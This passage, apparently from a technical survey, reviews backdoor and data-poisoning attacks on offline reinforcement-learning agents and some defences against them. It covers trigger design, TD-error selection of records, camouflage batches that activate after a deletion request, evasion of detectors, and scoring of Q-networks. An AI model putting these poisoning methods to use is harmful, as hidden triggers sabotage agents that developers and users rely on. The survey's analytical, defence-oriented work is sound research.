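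The 20-step results have also been hard to reproduce. Zhao and colleagues re-ran BAFFLE at the same 10% poisoning rate. The table gives the return without the trigger, then with a 20-step trigger.

| Task and learner | Gong and colleagues | Re-run by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, CQL | 4,700 → 1,710 | 4,695 → 4,576 |
| Half-Cheetah, IQL | 4,451 → 1,586 | 4,641 → 4,527 |
| Half-Cheetah, BCQ | 4,635 → 2,025 | 4,591 → 4,484 |
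| Walker2D, CQL | 3,507 → 1,656 | 3,402 → 2,175 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 1,629 → 724 | 1,227 → 825 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | 2,883 → 1,185 | 2,052 → 2,015 |

In the re-run, the Half-Cheetah agents lost about 2.5%, roughly what they would lose by earning nothing for 20 steps and then resuming their normal performance. The original figures imply that most of the loss came after the trigger ended. Neither paper explains the difference. Both papers found substantial drops with a single-step trigger every ten steps.

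Wang and colleagues also re-ran the attack with a trigger of six readings, shown for ten steps. The drop averaged 16.0% over six combinations of task and learner, with no drop for IQL on Hopper. So there is good evidence that BAFFLE plants a backdoor, but the damage from a short burst of the trigger is much less certain.

### Fine-tuning and detection

Developers often fine-tune a downloaded agent on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned agents on the clean records that the false ones had replaced, using a tenth of the original amount of training. With the trigger now present for one step in every 20, performance improved by 3.4%, 8.1% and 1.2% on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Carla-Lane, and fell by 0.9% on Walker2D. We would expect this from the averaging argument, because the clean records contain no triggered states, so training on them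 does not directly lower the bad action's value there.

They also tested three detectors developed for image classifiers. Activation clustering feeds a mixture of normal and triggered observations through the network and records the output of its second-to-last layer. It splits these outputs into two groups and flags the smaller group if it holds less than 35% of them. Spectral signatures flags the observations whose internal representations stand out most from the rest. The tester has to choose how many to flag. This experiment set the limit at 1.2 times the true number of poisoned observations, but a real tester wouldn't know that number.

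Gong and colleagues scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged observations that are poisoned with the share of poisoned observations that the method flags. A perfect detector scores 1. The average F1 was 0.14 on the robot tasks and 0.34 on the driving task.

Activation clustering did much better than these averages for some agents. On Carla-Lane, it scored 1.0 for CQL, 0.94 for IQL and 0.92 for TD3+BC, probably because the trigger, a white square, is so unlike the pixels around it. It also scored 0.82 for CQL on Walker2D, where the trigger is only three velocity readings, but it scored zero for several other agents. A poisoned Q-network can evidently represent triggered states differently enough to detect, but a tester can't rely on this. The test also requires a sample that already contains triggered observations, such as the poisoned log, so a tester who has only the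 trained network can't run it.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger from the network alone by looking for a small input change that forces one particular output. It identified only two of the 36 poisoned agents, perhaps because BAFFLE's bad action varies from state to state.

A fourth defence projects each observation onto a subspace meant to exclude the trigger. It helped some agents. Under the trigger, it raised the return of behavioural cloning on Hopper from 911 to 1,502, though the normal return was 3,544. The return of CQL on Half-Cheetah barely changed, from 4,016 to 4,001.

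Gong and colleagues also recommend that dataset owners publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. This would expose tampering by a third party, but not poisoning by an owner before computing the hash.

### CS-GBA: fewer records, chosen by TD error

In January 2026 Zhao and colleagues published CS-GBA, which alters half as many transitions as BAFFLE and chooses them deliberately. The attacker trains a Q-network on the clean log, ranks every transition by the size of its TD error, and alters the top 5%. Qiu and colleagues also used TD error to choose transitions, but to cause general damage, reasoning that those with large errors move the network's weights most.

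The argument for selecting transitions by TD error is incomplete, because the attack then changes each selected transition's state, action and reward, and therefore its TD error. In practice, the selection still strengthened the attack. With a trigger every ten steps, CQL's return on Walker2D was 2,972 when the attacker had altered a random 5% of transitions, and 452 when the attacker had altered the top 5% by TD error. On Hopper, the returns were 1,031 and 33. The benefit to the attacker was smaller on Half-Cheetah, and it almost disappeared on Walker2D when the trigger came every 20 steps.

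The trigger is a mismatch between readings. For example, two joint speeds may nearly always rise and fall together. The attack sets one to its 95th percentile in the log and leaves the other unchanged. Each value is within its normal range, so checking readings individually doesn't reveal the change, but the combination is rare. The attacker chooses which reading to change by computing the correlations between all the readings in the log.

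BAFFLE's median values are individually even more ordinary, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes the agent mistake normal states for triggered ones. When they used a median trigger in their own attack, CQL's normal return on Hopper fell from 1,941 to 978. On Half-Cheetah, the change made almost no difference.

To produce the bad action, the attacker starts from the logged action and follows the Q-network's gradient downhill:

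ã = Proj( a − η ∇ₐQ(s+δ, a) ).

The gradient ∇ₐQ, taken with respect to the action, gives the direction in which a small change to the motor commands would raise the Q-value fastest. The minus sign moves the action towards lower Q-values, η sets the size of the step, and Proj keeps the result within the permitted range. After a few small steps, the action should be worse but still resemble one that the policy that produced the log might have taken. The paper's abstract refers to the victim's Q-network, but the method uses the one the attacker trained.

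The false record keeps the original next state and receives a high reward, but it is unclear how high. The paper's text pairs the bad action with the maximum reward, whereas its algorithm listing uses the 75th percentile, as BAFFLE does. The description of the experiments doesn't make clear which was used. A cluster of maximum rewards would be much easier to spot in the log, and the larger rewards could account for some of CS-GBA's advantage over BAFFLE.

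### Why conservative training keeps the region

Zhao and colleagues tested three conservative algorithms, CQL, IQL and BCQ. In a triggered state the bad action is the logged one, so CQL's penalty raises its value, BCQ allows it as a candidate, and IQL has almost no other actions to compare it with.

The same argument applies to BAFFLE, so it doesn't explain why CS-GBA should need actions that resemble the log. The reason may be that the network uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary states. If an extreme action appears in the log only alongside the trigger, CQL lowers its value in ordinary states, and some of that reduction spreads to triggered states. The reduction should be smaller for an action close to normal behaviour.

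The evidence for this is mixed. Zhao and colleagues compared their gradient method with BAFFLE's approach of using bad actions from a reversed agent. They trained with CQL and presented the trigger every ten steps. On Walker2D, the gradient method did more damage, reducing the return to 452, compared with 994 for the reversed agent's actions. On Half-Cheetah it did less, reducing the return to 2,873, compared with 2,281. On Hopper, both methods reduced the return to 33, but the agent trained on the reversed agent's actions also had a poor return without the trigger, 997 compared with 1,941. Staying close to the log seems to help preserve normal behaviour on an unstable robot, but conservative training did not block the more extreme actions.

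The full results at 5% poisoning were as follows.

| Task and learner | No trigger | Every 10 steps | Every 50 steps | One 20-step burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, CQL | 3,430 | 452 | 3,176 | 1,791 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 1,429 | 141 | 1,061 | 829 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | 2,035 | 372 | 1,518 | 1,169 |
| Half-Cheetah, CQL | 4,726 | 2,873 | 4,266 | 4,371 |
| Half-Cheetah, IQL | 4,672 | 2,395 | 3,826 | 4,467 |
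| Half-Cheetah, BCQ | 4,607 | 3,288 | 4,272 | 4,425 |
| Hopper, CQL | 1,941 | 33 | 1,930 | 1,256 |
| Hopper, IQL | 1,057 | 35 | 997 | 826 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 2,174 | 1,139 | 2,060 | 1,872 |

When the trigger appeared every ten steps, CS-GBA did more damage than BAFFLE in eight of the nine combinations, despite altering half as many records. The exception was CQL on Hopper, where the BAFFLE agent already performed badly without the trigger. With a 20-step burst, CS-GBA did more damage in six of the nine. The paper reports single averages without the spread between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

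The timing of the trigger can matter more than the choice of learner. CQL on Walker2D still earned a return of 3,166 when the trigger appeared every 20 steps, but only 452 when it appeared every ten. Apparently the robot could regain its balance in 20 steps but not in ten. A tester who found the right trigger but showed it too rarely could see a nearly normal return and dismiss the trigger.

Adding more false records made the attack easier to notice because it also lowered the normal return. At 10% poisoning, CQL's return on Walker2D under the ten-step trigger fell further, to 213, but its normal return dropped to 2,382. On Hopper, the normal return fell to 937.

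### UBA-ORL: a deletion request that activates the backdoor

BAFFLE and CS-GBA produce an agent that fails as soon as the trigger appears. UBA-ORL, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps that response weak until after the provider has audited the agent. The attacker contributes two batches of trajectories. The backdoor batch combines the trigger with bad actions and 75th-percentile rewards, as in BAFFLE. The camouflage batch has the same trigger and rewards but keeps the original, sensible actions.

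While both batches are in the log, the camouflage adds records of good actions in triggered states to the backdoor batch's bad ones, and the rewards don't favor the bad actions. In three of the six configurations, the camouflage batch was two or three times as large as the backdoor batch, and in the others the two were equal in size. The attacker later asks the provider to delete the camouflage. If the provider agrees and updates the agent, all the remaining triggered records contain bad actions.

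This works only if the provider tracks batches separately and lets a contributor withdraw just one. A provider that deleted all of the contributor's data would also delete the backdoor batch.

Wang and colleagues tested three learners on two robots and showed the trigger for ten steps. In the main experiment, the provider complied with the deletion request by retraining from scratch. The altered trajectories, including the camouflage, made up 10% of the log in five of the six learner-robot pairs and 15% in the sixth, BCQ on Hopper.

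| Task and learner | Before deletion: no trigger | Before deletion: trigger | After deletion: no trigger | After deletion: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 3,646 | 3,473 | 3,637 | 2,703 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 3,443 | 2,780 | 3,595 | 1,969 |
| Hopper, IQL | 3,600 | 2,664 | 2,825 | 1,715 |
| Walker2D, TD3+BC | 3,272 | 3,141 | 3,116 | 2,330 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | 1,716 | 1,822 | 2,654 | 1,777 |
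| Walker2D, IQL | 1,712 | 1,494 | 1,438 | 974 |

The trigger reduced returns by an average of 10.1% before the deletion and 33.5% afterwards. Part of that increase comes from BCQ on Walker2D, where the drop grew by 39 percentage points mainly because the agent got better at the ordinary task. Its normal return rose by 938, while its return under the trigger barely changed, from 1,822 to 1,777. The other five agents did clearly worse under the trigger after the deletion.

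To check that the camouflage was responsible, Wang and colleagues also deleted an equal number of clean trajectories. The trigger then lowered TD3+BC's score on Hopper by 244 points, compared with 934 after deleting the camouflage. Deleting the camouflage had the larger effect in all six configurations. The contrast was weaker when the trigger appeared every 10 or 20 steps, because deleting clean data then led to sizeable drops too.

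Full retraining is slow, so a provider might prefer an approximate method. Gong, Li and colleagues describe one in *TrajDeleter* (2025) that takes about 1.5% of the time. It first lowers the Q-values on the trajectories to be forgotten while keeping them high on the rest, then moves the values on the remaining data back towards the original agent's. When Wang and colleagues tried it in three configurations, the drop under the trigger rose to between 25.1% and 33.4%. This increase was 69–91% of the increase after full retraining, so the backdoor can survive an imperfect deletion.

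Deletion can also repair an agent if somebody knows which trajectories are poisoned. In one *TrajDeleter* test, poisoned actions with no trigger cut the average return on Hopper by 37.0%. Deleting the poisoned trajectories brought the return back to within 0.1% of that of agents retrained on clean data. UBA-ORL uses the same operation to attack the provider, who has no reason to suspect the trajectories that remain.

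Under the attack's threat model, the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm, but in the experiments Wang and colleagues trained the bad agent with the same family of algorithm as the victim and chose the mix of backdoor and camouflage separately for each configuration. They state that their results don't show that one fixed mix would transfer between learners. As a possible defence, they suggest auditing the agent's response to triggers just before and just after each deletion. That requires knowing or finding the trigger, since the agents before and after a deletion may differ little on ordinary states.

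### BadRL: choosing states by the cost of a mistake

Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL* (2024), use Q-values to decide where to attack. For a chosen bad action a†, they define the attack value of a state as

Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a†),

where π*(s) is the best action. This is the loss V* − Q* from the definition of an error region, calculated for the action the attacker wants. The attacker places the trigger only in states where the loss is among the highest seen so far, so the few poisoned states are ones where a single wrong action is expensive. CS-GBA's ranking by TD error can pick out different states, because a record can have a large TD error where the choice of action hardly matters.

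BadRL also tunes the trigger so that training on triggered states moves the weights in much the same direction as training on clean ones. Ordinary training should then reinforce the backdoor rather than erase it.

On four Atari games, Cui and colleagues poisoned 0.002–0.003% of training steps. The agents took the attacker's action in every triggered state, and their scores fell by 75.9% (Qbert) to 100% (Pong), although the trigger appeared on fewer than 5% of test steps in each game. Without the trigger, the agents kept at least 93.9% of normal performance. Neural Cleanse failed to locate the trigger, and the projection defence that Gong and colleagues had tried did not disable it.

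These agents learned online, and in the strongest version of the attack the attacker could override their actions during training. The attacker also had a simulator for estimating Q*. An attacker with only a log could estimate the same gap from an offline Q-network, but the estimate would be least reliable for bad actions that the log rarely contains. The tiny poisoning rate is therefore weak evidence of how many records an attacker would need to poison in a fixed log.

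### The shape of each region

A robot's state in these experiments is a list of readings, 11 for Hopper and 17 for Half-Cheetah and Walker2D. BAFFLE's trigger fixes three of them, so the planted region is a thin slice of the state space that contains a triggered version of every posture the robot can take. UBA-ORL fixes six readings, which makes a narrower slice. CS-GBA's formula fixes one, but the network presumably also responds to the mismatch between that reading and the others. If a high value of that reading were enough to set off the bad action, the agents would have performed worse without the trigger.

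The more readings a trigger fixes, the less likely an ordinary test is to enter the region by chance. Suppose a reading counts as a match if it falls within a band that holds 5% of its normal values, and the readings vary independently. One reading then matches on one step in 20, three match together on one step in 8,000, and six on one in 64 million. Real joint speeds are correlated, so the true figures will differ.

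BadRL's region is more like a set of scattered patches, since the attacker poisons only states where a bad action does a lot of damage and can vary the trigger to suit them. CS-GBA's region may also be somewhat patchy, because its false records are concentrated where TD errors were high. The papers measure returns and success rates but do not map the regions, so it is unclear how evenly the bad behaviour covers a slice.

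The attacks also differ in what the attacker must have.

| Attack | Share altered | Needed before or during training | Needed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFFLE | 10% of transitions | The log | A way to show the trigger |
| CS-GBA | 5% of transitions | The log and a Q-network trained on it | A way to show the trigger |
| UBA-ORL | 10–15% of trajectories | A sample of the log and the right to contribute | Deletion of one batch, and a way to show the trigger |
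| BadRL | 0.002–0.003% of training steps | A simulator and access to online training | A way to show the trigger in chosen states |

Outside a simulator, the hardest part of the attack may be showing the agent the trigger. An attacker can put a white patch in front of a camera, but setting a robot's velocity readings means tampering with its sensors. Wang and colleagues point out that redundant sensors and checks for physically inconsistent readings make this harder. CS-GBA's trigger passes checks on individual readings, but a check on whether the readings fit together could expose it, because the agent has learned to recognise the trigger by the mismatch between them.

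## Planting a region among ordinary states

An attacker who uses an artificial trigger has to find a way to show it to the deployed agent. An error region made of ordinary states needs no trigger, because the agent can reach it during normal work. But the log may already contain accurate records of those states, which bring the bad action's value back down, and a tester may visit them. The best targets are therefore states that are rare in both the log and the tests but that the agent will sometimes reach after deployment.

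Researchers divide poisoning attacks into integrity attacks, which cause errors on chosen inputs, and availability attacks, which make a model worse in general. A developer can detect an availability attack just by measuring the agent's return. Several attacks on offline learning are availability attacks, although an attacker could adapt their methods to plant a confined error region.

### Aligning training with a chosen mistake

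In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) made game-playing agents misbehave in a single game state by slightly changing some of their training images. They did not change the recorded actions or rewards.

It exploits the way shared weights carry an update from one state to another. The attacker picks a target state and a bad action, and defines an adversarial loss, L_adv, that is small when the agent is likely to take that action there. Ordinary training lowers a different loss, L_train, by moving the weights a small step η against its gradient. To a first approximation, this step changes the adversarial loss by

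−η ∇L_train · ∇L_adv.

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the change is negative, so ordinary training also teaches the bad action. To bring this about, the attacker adjusts the pixels of some training images to minimise

1 − cos(∇L_train, ∇L_adv),

where the cosine is 1 for gradients with the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. A limit on each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, keeps the changes hard to see. In the experiments, the target state did not occur during training, so a developer who looked for suspicious records of it would have found no records at all.

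In the game Breakout, the agent moves a paddle and has four actions. Changing each colour value by at most 1 was enough to make agents choose any of the four at the target position, with no loss of score. However, clean agents had chosen all four about equally often there, which suggests that the choice hardly mattered. If so, the position lies outside the error region for any reasonable margin, even though the attacker controlled the agent's action there.

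Seaquest was a harder test. It has 18 actions, and at the target position clean agents had a 72% probability of moving up and right while firing, so the choice of action probably mattered. The attacker altered 25% of the training images. The table gives the probability of the attacker's action at the target position and the score in normal play, averaged over ten agents. Clean agents scored 1,696.

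| Attacker's action | Probability (change of at most 1) | Normal score | Probability (change of at most 8) | Normal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 1,126 | 93% | 948 |
| Down | 30% | 951 | 66% | 858 |
| Down-left | 79% | 927 | 85% | 842 |
| Up-right | 76% | 1,979 | 88% | 2,139 |

Under the stronger attack, agents that learned to go left, down or down-left lost 44–50% of their normal score. Only "up-right" left the score intact, and Foley and colleagues suggest that it differs little from what clean agents prefer. So the attack planted a mistake at one chosen position, but when the mistake was likely to be serious, a developer who knew what a clean agent should score would have noticed the drop in an ordinary test.

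An artificial mark was easier to plant. Agents trained with 5% of the images altered took the attacker's action with a probability of 97% or more when a pattern of vertical lines covered a quarter of the Breakout screen. Their normal scores fell only slightly.

These agents learned online with PPO, which discards old experience as the policy changes. The attacker read the agent's current weights and computed new image changes throughout training. Someone who poisons a log must instead choose one set of changes that works for all the weights the network will pass through. When Foley and colleagues computed the changes on a separate Breakout agent, the attack failed for all four actions, even with every training image altered. They suspect this was because the two agents had different starting weights and were at different stages of training. For offline Q-learning, this failure is probably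 more informative than the successes, because the attacker can only compute changes on a substitute for the victim's network.

A fixed log does help the attacker in one way, because the learner trains on the same poisoned records repeatedly. Foley and colleagues suggest computing the changes on several stand-in agents at once, so that the changes don't depend on one agent's weights. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* also uses this kind of gradient matching to craft false transitions for its attack on learned world models.

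### Triggers that occur naturally

An attacker can also keep the trigger but build it from things the environment already contains. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, define an in-distribution trigger as a pattern in observations that the environment can produce by itself. In a game, this could be an unusual arrangement of ordinary objects, rather than a greyed-out corner of the screen. The attacker may be able to arrange the objects, or can wait for the pattern to occur.

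Ashcraft and Karra's main example is LavaWorld, in which an agent crosses a grid to a green goal square through the one gap in a line of lava squares. They added three more lava squares, which sometimes formed a T or a cross with the line. Once the agent saw this shape, it could earn a reward only by stepping into one of the shape's lava squares. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test runs without the shape, and went to the lava in 94 of 100 runs with it.

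Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, describe four environments for studying backdoors. A version of LavaWorld has an artificial trigger that rescales or shifts the numbers in the observation. The other three have in-distribution triggers:

- Randomized LavaWorld scatters ten lava squares over the grid. The trigger is five lava squares in the shape of a plus sign, and the agent should respond by stepping into one of them.
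- In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to pick the matching object at the end. The walls have random colours. A particular sequence of colours makes the agent pick the wrong object.
- In Modified Safety Gymnasium, a wheeled robot has to reach a green circle and avoid a red one while blocks drift around it. Two blocks at set angles to the robot make it head for the red circle.

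The difficulty of planting these backdoors varied widely. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, 239 of 240 robots learned the triggered behaviour to a 95% success rate, but in Randomized LavaWorld only 99 of 741 agents did. Some of the others apparently failed to learn even the ordinary task, since only 622 of the 741 reached 95% on it, compared with all 496 clean agents. An attacker with a simulator can discard the failures and publish a success, but one who poisons a log can't, because the victim runs the training.

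Colorful Memory also gives evidence about the edges of a planted region. Poisoned agents often picked the wrong object when the wall colours merely resembled the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced these errors by using near-miss colours in half of the clean training environments. This fits the analysis of shared weights, in which an error spreads to similar states unless accurate records of those states prevent this.

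The choice of pattern also determines how likely a tester is to meet it by chance. The longer wall trigger covers nine squares, each with six possible colours, so there are about 10 million patterns. If the colours are uniformly random, a million test runs have about a 9% chance of including the trigger. A shorter version covers three squares and has 216 possible patterns, so it would appear four or five times in 1,000 runs. But the success rate would fall by only about half a percentage point, and the tester would have to examine the failed runs to find what they had in common.

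Some natural patterns are too common to hide a backdoor. In a second example from Ashcraft and Karra, several pursuers have to surround a target that moves at random, and the backdoor makes one pursuer stop one step short. It activates whenever the pursuers are about to succeed, so ordinary testing would reveal it almost at once.

It can also be unclear whether a pattern counts as natural. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, two drifting blocks may briefly take up the trigger positions by chance. During the attack, the blocks follow the robot and hold those positions, which would almost never happen naturally. Ashcraft and colleagues still call the trigger in-distribution because their agents see only one moment at a time. Their reported 98% success rate is for the sustained trigger, so it is weak evidence of what a brief, accidental one would do.

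All of these agents learned online, from environments whose rewards the attacker had changed. Most used PPO, typically with two poisoned environments alongside eight clean ones. The robots used OPAC2, which has an actor and a Q-network and is therefore the closest of these algorithms to deep Q-learning. The attacker could always generate as many triggered runs as training required. With a fixed log, the attacker would have to find the pattern in existing records or fabricate trajectories that contain it. For a one-in-10-million pattern, the log would hold almost no accurate records to offset the false ones, so the attack should work much as it does with an artificial trigger. For a more common pattern, the attacker would need more false records.

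### Erasing rare behaviour

An attacker can also create an error region by taking good behaviour out of the log. Zhou and colleagues did this by altering rare sequences to resemble common ones. In outline, a clustering algorithm first sorts all the logged state–action pairs into a small number of groups (eight for Walker2D). The attacker then cuts the trajectories into sequences of about five steps, writes each sequence as a list of group labels and merges consecutive repeats to get what Zhou and colleagues call a decision pattern. For a car, "straight, straight, turn, turn, straight" becomes the pattern "straight, turn, straight".

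Next, the attacker counts how often each pattern occurs and selects the rarest ones. For each sequence with a rare pattern, the attacker generates several slightly altered versions and keeps the one whose new pattern is most common in the log. Merging the repeats keeps long stretches of similar behaviour from dominating the counts. Without merging, the attack cut CQL's return on Walker2D by 69% instead of 86%.

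The theoretical argument extends the concentrability coefficient from single steps to sequences. If the learned policy is at most C times as likely as the log's policy to take each action, it is at most Cˡ times as likely to produce a given sequence of l actions. With C = 3 and five steps, the limit is 243. The bound on the error in Q-values grows by the same factor, but the actual error may be far below the bound. The coefficient also covers only sequences in the log, so it omits any sequence that the attacker erases completely. The theory therefore explains why an attacker would target rare sequences better than it explains the resulting damage.

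According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 1% of the data cut performance by 90%. For this result, the attacker first trained an agent on the clean log and clustered the features its network had learned. Clustering the raw data instead cut performance by 83% on average. The experiments used one random seed per environment, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

Two other results make the cause less clear. Behavioural cloning, which has no Q-values, lost 82–93% of its return in the feature-based version. This loss is surprisingly large for an algorithm imitating a log in which 99% of the records are intact and the rest have changed by at most 5%, so an independent replication would be valuable. Deleting the rare sequences also did less damage than altering them, though the damage should be about equal if missing coverage were the whole explanation. Zhou and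 colleagues suggest that the altered sequences also distort the common patterns they come to resemble.

As tested, this is an availability attack, which cut CQL's return on Hopper from 3,158 to 234. Zhou and colleagues did not test a targeted version, in which an attacker would delete or alter only the records that show how to handle one rare situation, such as a car recovering from a skid. The car would then drive normally until it skidded. Conservative training could make the failure more likely, because it steers the agent away from actions that the log doesn't support, which would now include the right one. If the attacker deleted the records instead of altering them, every remaining record would be accurate, so a search for false data would find nothing. The developer could repair the agent only by obtaining the missing examples.

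### Replacing the most important actions

Some logs contain no rewards when the attacker gets hold of them. A record of human driving, for example, may list only the car's sensor readings and the driver's actions, and a developer may add rewards later. *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAPA, an attack for such logs that replaces the actions contributing most to a trajectory's success.

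The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides credit among the members of a group. A member's share is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the group could assemble. Suppose two logged steps are worth 2 and 4 on their own and 10 together. The first step adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 4. The other step adds 4 or 8, so its share is 6. The calculation uses these orders only to divide credit and leaves the steps in their original sequence.

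In SAPA, the members are the state–action pairs in a trajectory. The attacker values a subset of them by estimating the trajectory's expected total score given that subset. A network trained to distinguish expert actions from other logged actions produces the scores, so the attacker needs a small set of expert data. A second network then generates the replacement actions.

He, Yu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which actions to replace. The simplest is to choose at random. The advantage method uses rewards to pick actions that are much better than what the agent would usually do in the same state. Scores are on the D4RL scale, and all the logs mix expert data with medium-quality data. DT stands for Decision Transformer.

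| Task and learner | Clean | Random | Advantage | SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, BCQ | 86.7 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| Half-Cheetah, CQL | 92.8 | 43.4 | 17.4 | 18.7 |
| Hopper, CQL | 106.8 | 31.5 | 26.5 | 23.4 |
| Hopper, IQL | 97.4 | 32.3 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 109.9 | 62.4 | 27.1 | 25.7 |
| Walker2D, DT | 107.7 | 53.7 | 29.7 | 27.6 |

SAPA did more damage than the advantage method in five of the six cases, but the differences are about one to three points and the reported spread is three to five, so it is safer to conclude that SAPA did about as well without seeing any rewards. Choosing carefully which actions to replace made a large difference on Walker2D and for CQL on Half-Cheetah. In the other three cases, choosing at random did most of the damage that careful choice did, so the replacement actions themselves must matter a lot.

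Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that altering high-value sequences did less harm than altering rare ones. The results probably differ because they changed each action by at most 5%, whereas SAPA substitutes a new action. A small change to a common, valuable behaviour leaves the agent with plenty of good examples, but replacing the action teaches it something different. The SAPA paper doesn't state what share of the actions the attack replaced, so its efficiency is hard to compare with that of the coverage attack.

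SAPA also lowers performance in general, so a routine test would expose it. An attacker could use the same ranking to choose a few states where a mistake loses a lot of reward, as BadRL does with Q-values, but the experiments measured only overall scores.

### Failures that begin with fine-tuning

Many developers train an agent offline and then let it continue learning in the real environment. *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL* (Yu, Kang and Zhang, 2024) presents an attack on this two-stage process. The agent performs normally after offline training, so it passes its tests, but its performance drops when fine-tuning begins.

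The preprint *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning* explains the idea with a one-state task. In a smaller version, action A is truly worth 8 and appears often in the log. Action B is truly worth 1 and never appears, and CQL's conservative estimate of its value is 0. Suppose an attack raises both estimates by 9.

| | True value | Clean estimate | Poisoned estimate | After trying A online |
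|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 8 | 8 | 17 | 8 |
| Action B | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The poisoned agent still prefers A, so its behaviour looks normal when tested. During fine-tuning it tries A, receives the true reward and lowers its estimate for A to 8. B, which it has not yet tried, now looks better, so the agent switches to B and does worse until it corrects that estimate too. In a task with many states and actions, it may have to make many such mistakes.

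An attacker who can edit only rewards cannot set the Q-values directly. Yu and colleagues therefore search for reward changes that maximise

average Q(s,a) over random actions − β × (CQL's penalty),

where Q is what a network learns from the altered log. The first term inflates the values of actions that the log may not contain. The second keeps the network close to what CQL would normally learn, so that the agent still behaves well offline, and β sets the balance between the two. Every change to the rewards alters the trained network, so the attacker has to estimate how the final Q-values respond to each reward. The attacker does this on a stand-in agent, without access to the victim's network.

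The victim agents trained offline with CQL. In the robot tasks, the attack changed the rewards of 2% of the transitions, and the agents switched to soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, for fine-tuning. After offline training, the poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones. During fine-tuning, their return fell from about 3,000 to 2,600 on Hopper and from 3,800 to 2,500 on Walker2D, where clean agents stayed between 3,200 and 4,000. In Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which reaching the goal earns 1, the average return fell from 0.65 to 0.3. These returns are averages over five training runs.

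The drops are temporary, because the agent's new experience is accurate and eventually outweighs the false rewards. The reward changes were also large. On Hopper, normal rewards lie between 0 and 6, and the attack could change a reward by up to 5, and by up to 4 on average. The attack limited the size of each change but did not keep the resulting rewards within their normal range, so a simple range check might catch some of the false rewards.

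Before fine-tuning, the greedy action in the example state is still A, so the state is not in the error region. It enters the region when fine-tuning changes the weights. Running the offline policy therefore cannot reveal the fault, but comparing its Q-values with actual returns might, because a Q-value of 17 is higher than any return the agent can earn.

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for when data is corrupted in both the offline and online stages. The method keeps a frozen copy of the offline policy alongside one that continues to learn. The frozen copy could let the agent return to its earlier behaviour, but it would also preserve any error region already in the offline policy.

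Fine-tuning can also expose an error region that already existed. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the left corridor, and its Q-network gives a bad action the highest Q-value at one point in the right corridor. That point is in the error region even though the robot never goes there, because the definition depends on what the network would do in a state, not on how often the agent visits it. The standard test measures no loss until fine-tuning, a blocked corridor or a new starting point sends the robot to the right.

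Ashcraft and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in Randomized LavaWorld. When they placed the plus sign at random, the agent sometimes reached the goal without seeing the sign. They therefore put the sign in or near the agent's view, and decided which behaviour to count as correct based on whether the agent had seen it.

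## Searching the Q-network itself

A tester who has the trained Q-network can compute its values in any state, including states the agent never visits. But in an error region, the attacker has corrupted these values so that the bad action has a higher value than the good one, and the tester can't recognize the mistake from the values alone. The tester has to compare them with something the attacker hasn't touched, such as trusted transitions, a second network trained on separate data, or a written safety rule.

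### Scoring actions against a reference

A tester who has trusted transitions can compute the TD error of each, which is the target minus the network's estimate. A large negative TD error means the network overestimates the action's value. In the earlier example with states s0, s1 and s2, false rewards of +2 for turning left raised Q(s2, left) to 1.4. An accurate record of a left turn has a target of −1, so its TD error is −2.4. The false records have TD errors of only 0.6.

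This score can miss earlier states in the error region, because the target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value. In s0, the poisoned agent gives up a guaranteed reward of 1 to move to s1. The network values that move at 1.13. The target computed from an accurate record is also 1.13, because the value of s1 is inflated too, so the TD error is zero even though s0 is in the error region. The score also requires trusted records of the bad action, which are scarce in logs from competent operators. Random rewards add noise. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability and then the run ends, a correct estimate of 5 has a TD error of 5 or −5 on every record, so the tester has to average over many records.

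A second network can estimate the value of actions that the trusted records leave out. Call the suspect network A, its greedy action g_A(s), and the second network B. The score

max Q_B(s,a) − Q_B(s, g_A(s))

is the loss that B predicts from A's choice. It has the same form as V* − Q* in the definition of an error region. If B is accurate, the score is 2 in s2 and 0.19 in s0, so it catches the state that the TD error missed. It also ignores harmless differences, such as A rating every action 100 points too high.

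The two networks need data from different sources. If a developer splits a log at random and 10% of it is poisoned, each half will be about 10% poisoned and both networks will probably learn the same mistake. Splitting by contributor is safer, unless the attacker contributed under several names. Even two networks trained on clean data will disagree where data are thin, which means many high scores will come from ordinary extrapolation errors.

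A tester can score states against a safety rule without any data. If the rule forbids certain actions in certain states, the score is the highest Q-value among the forbidden actions minus the highest among the permitted ones. A positive score means that the greedy action breaks the rule. But a rule against accelerating towards a nearby obstacle won't detect a backdoor that makes a car stop on a motorway. The tester also has to express the rule in terms of the network's inputs, which is easy for a distance sensor and hard for a camera image.

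With any of these scores, the tester still has to decide which states to check. If the agent has a backdoor, ordinary records won't contain the trigger, so the tester has to search for it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

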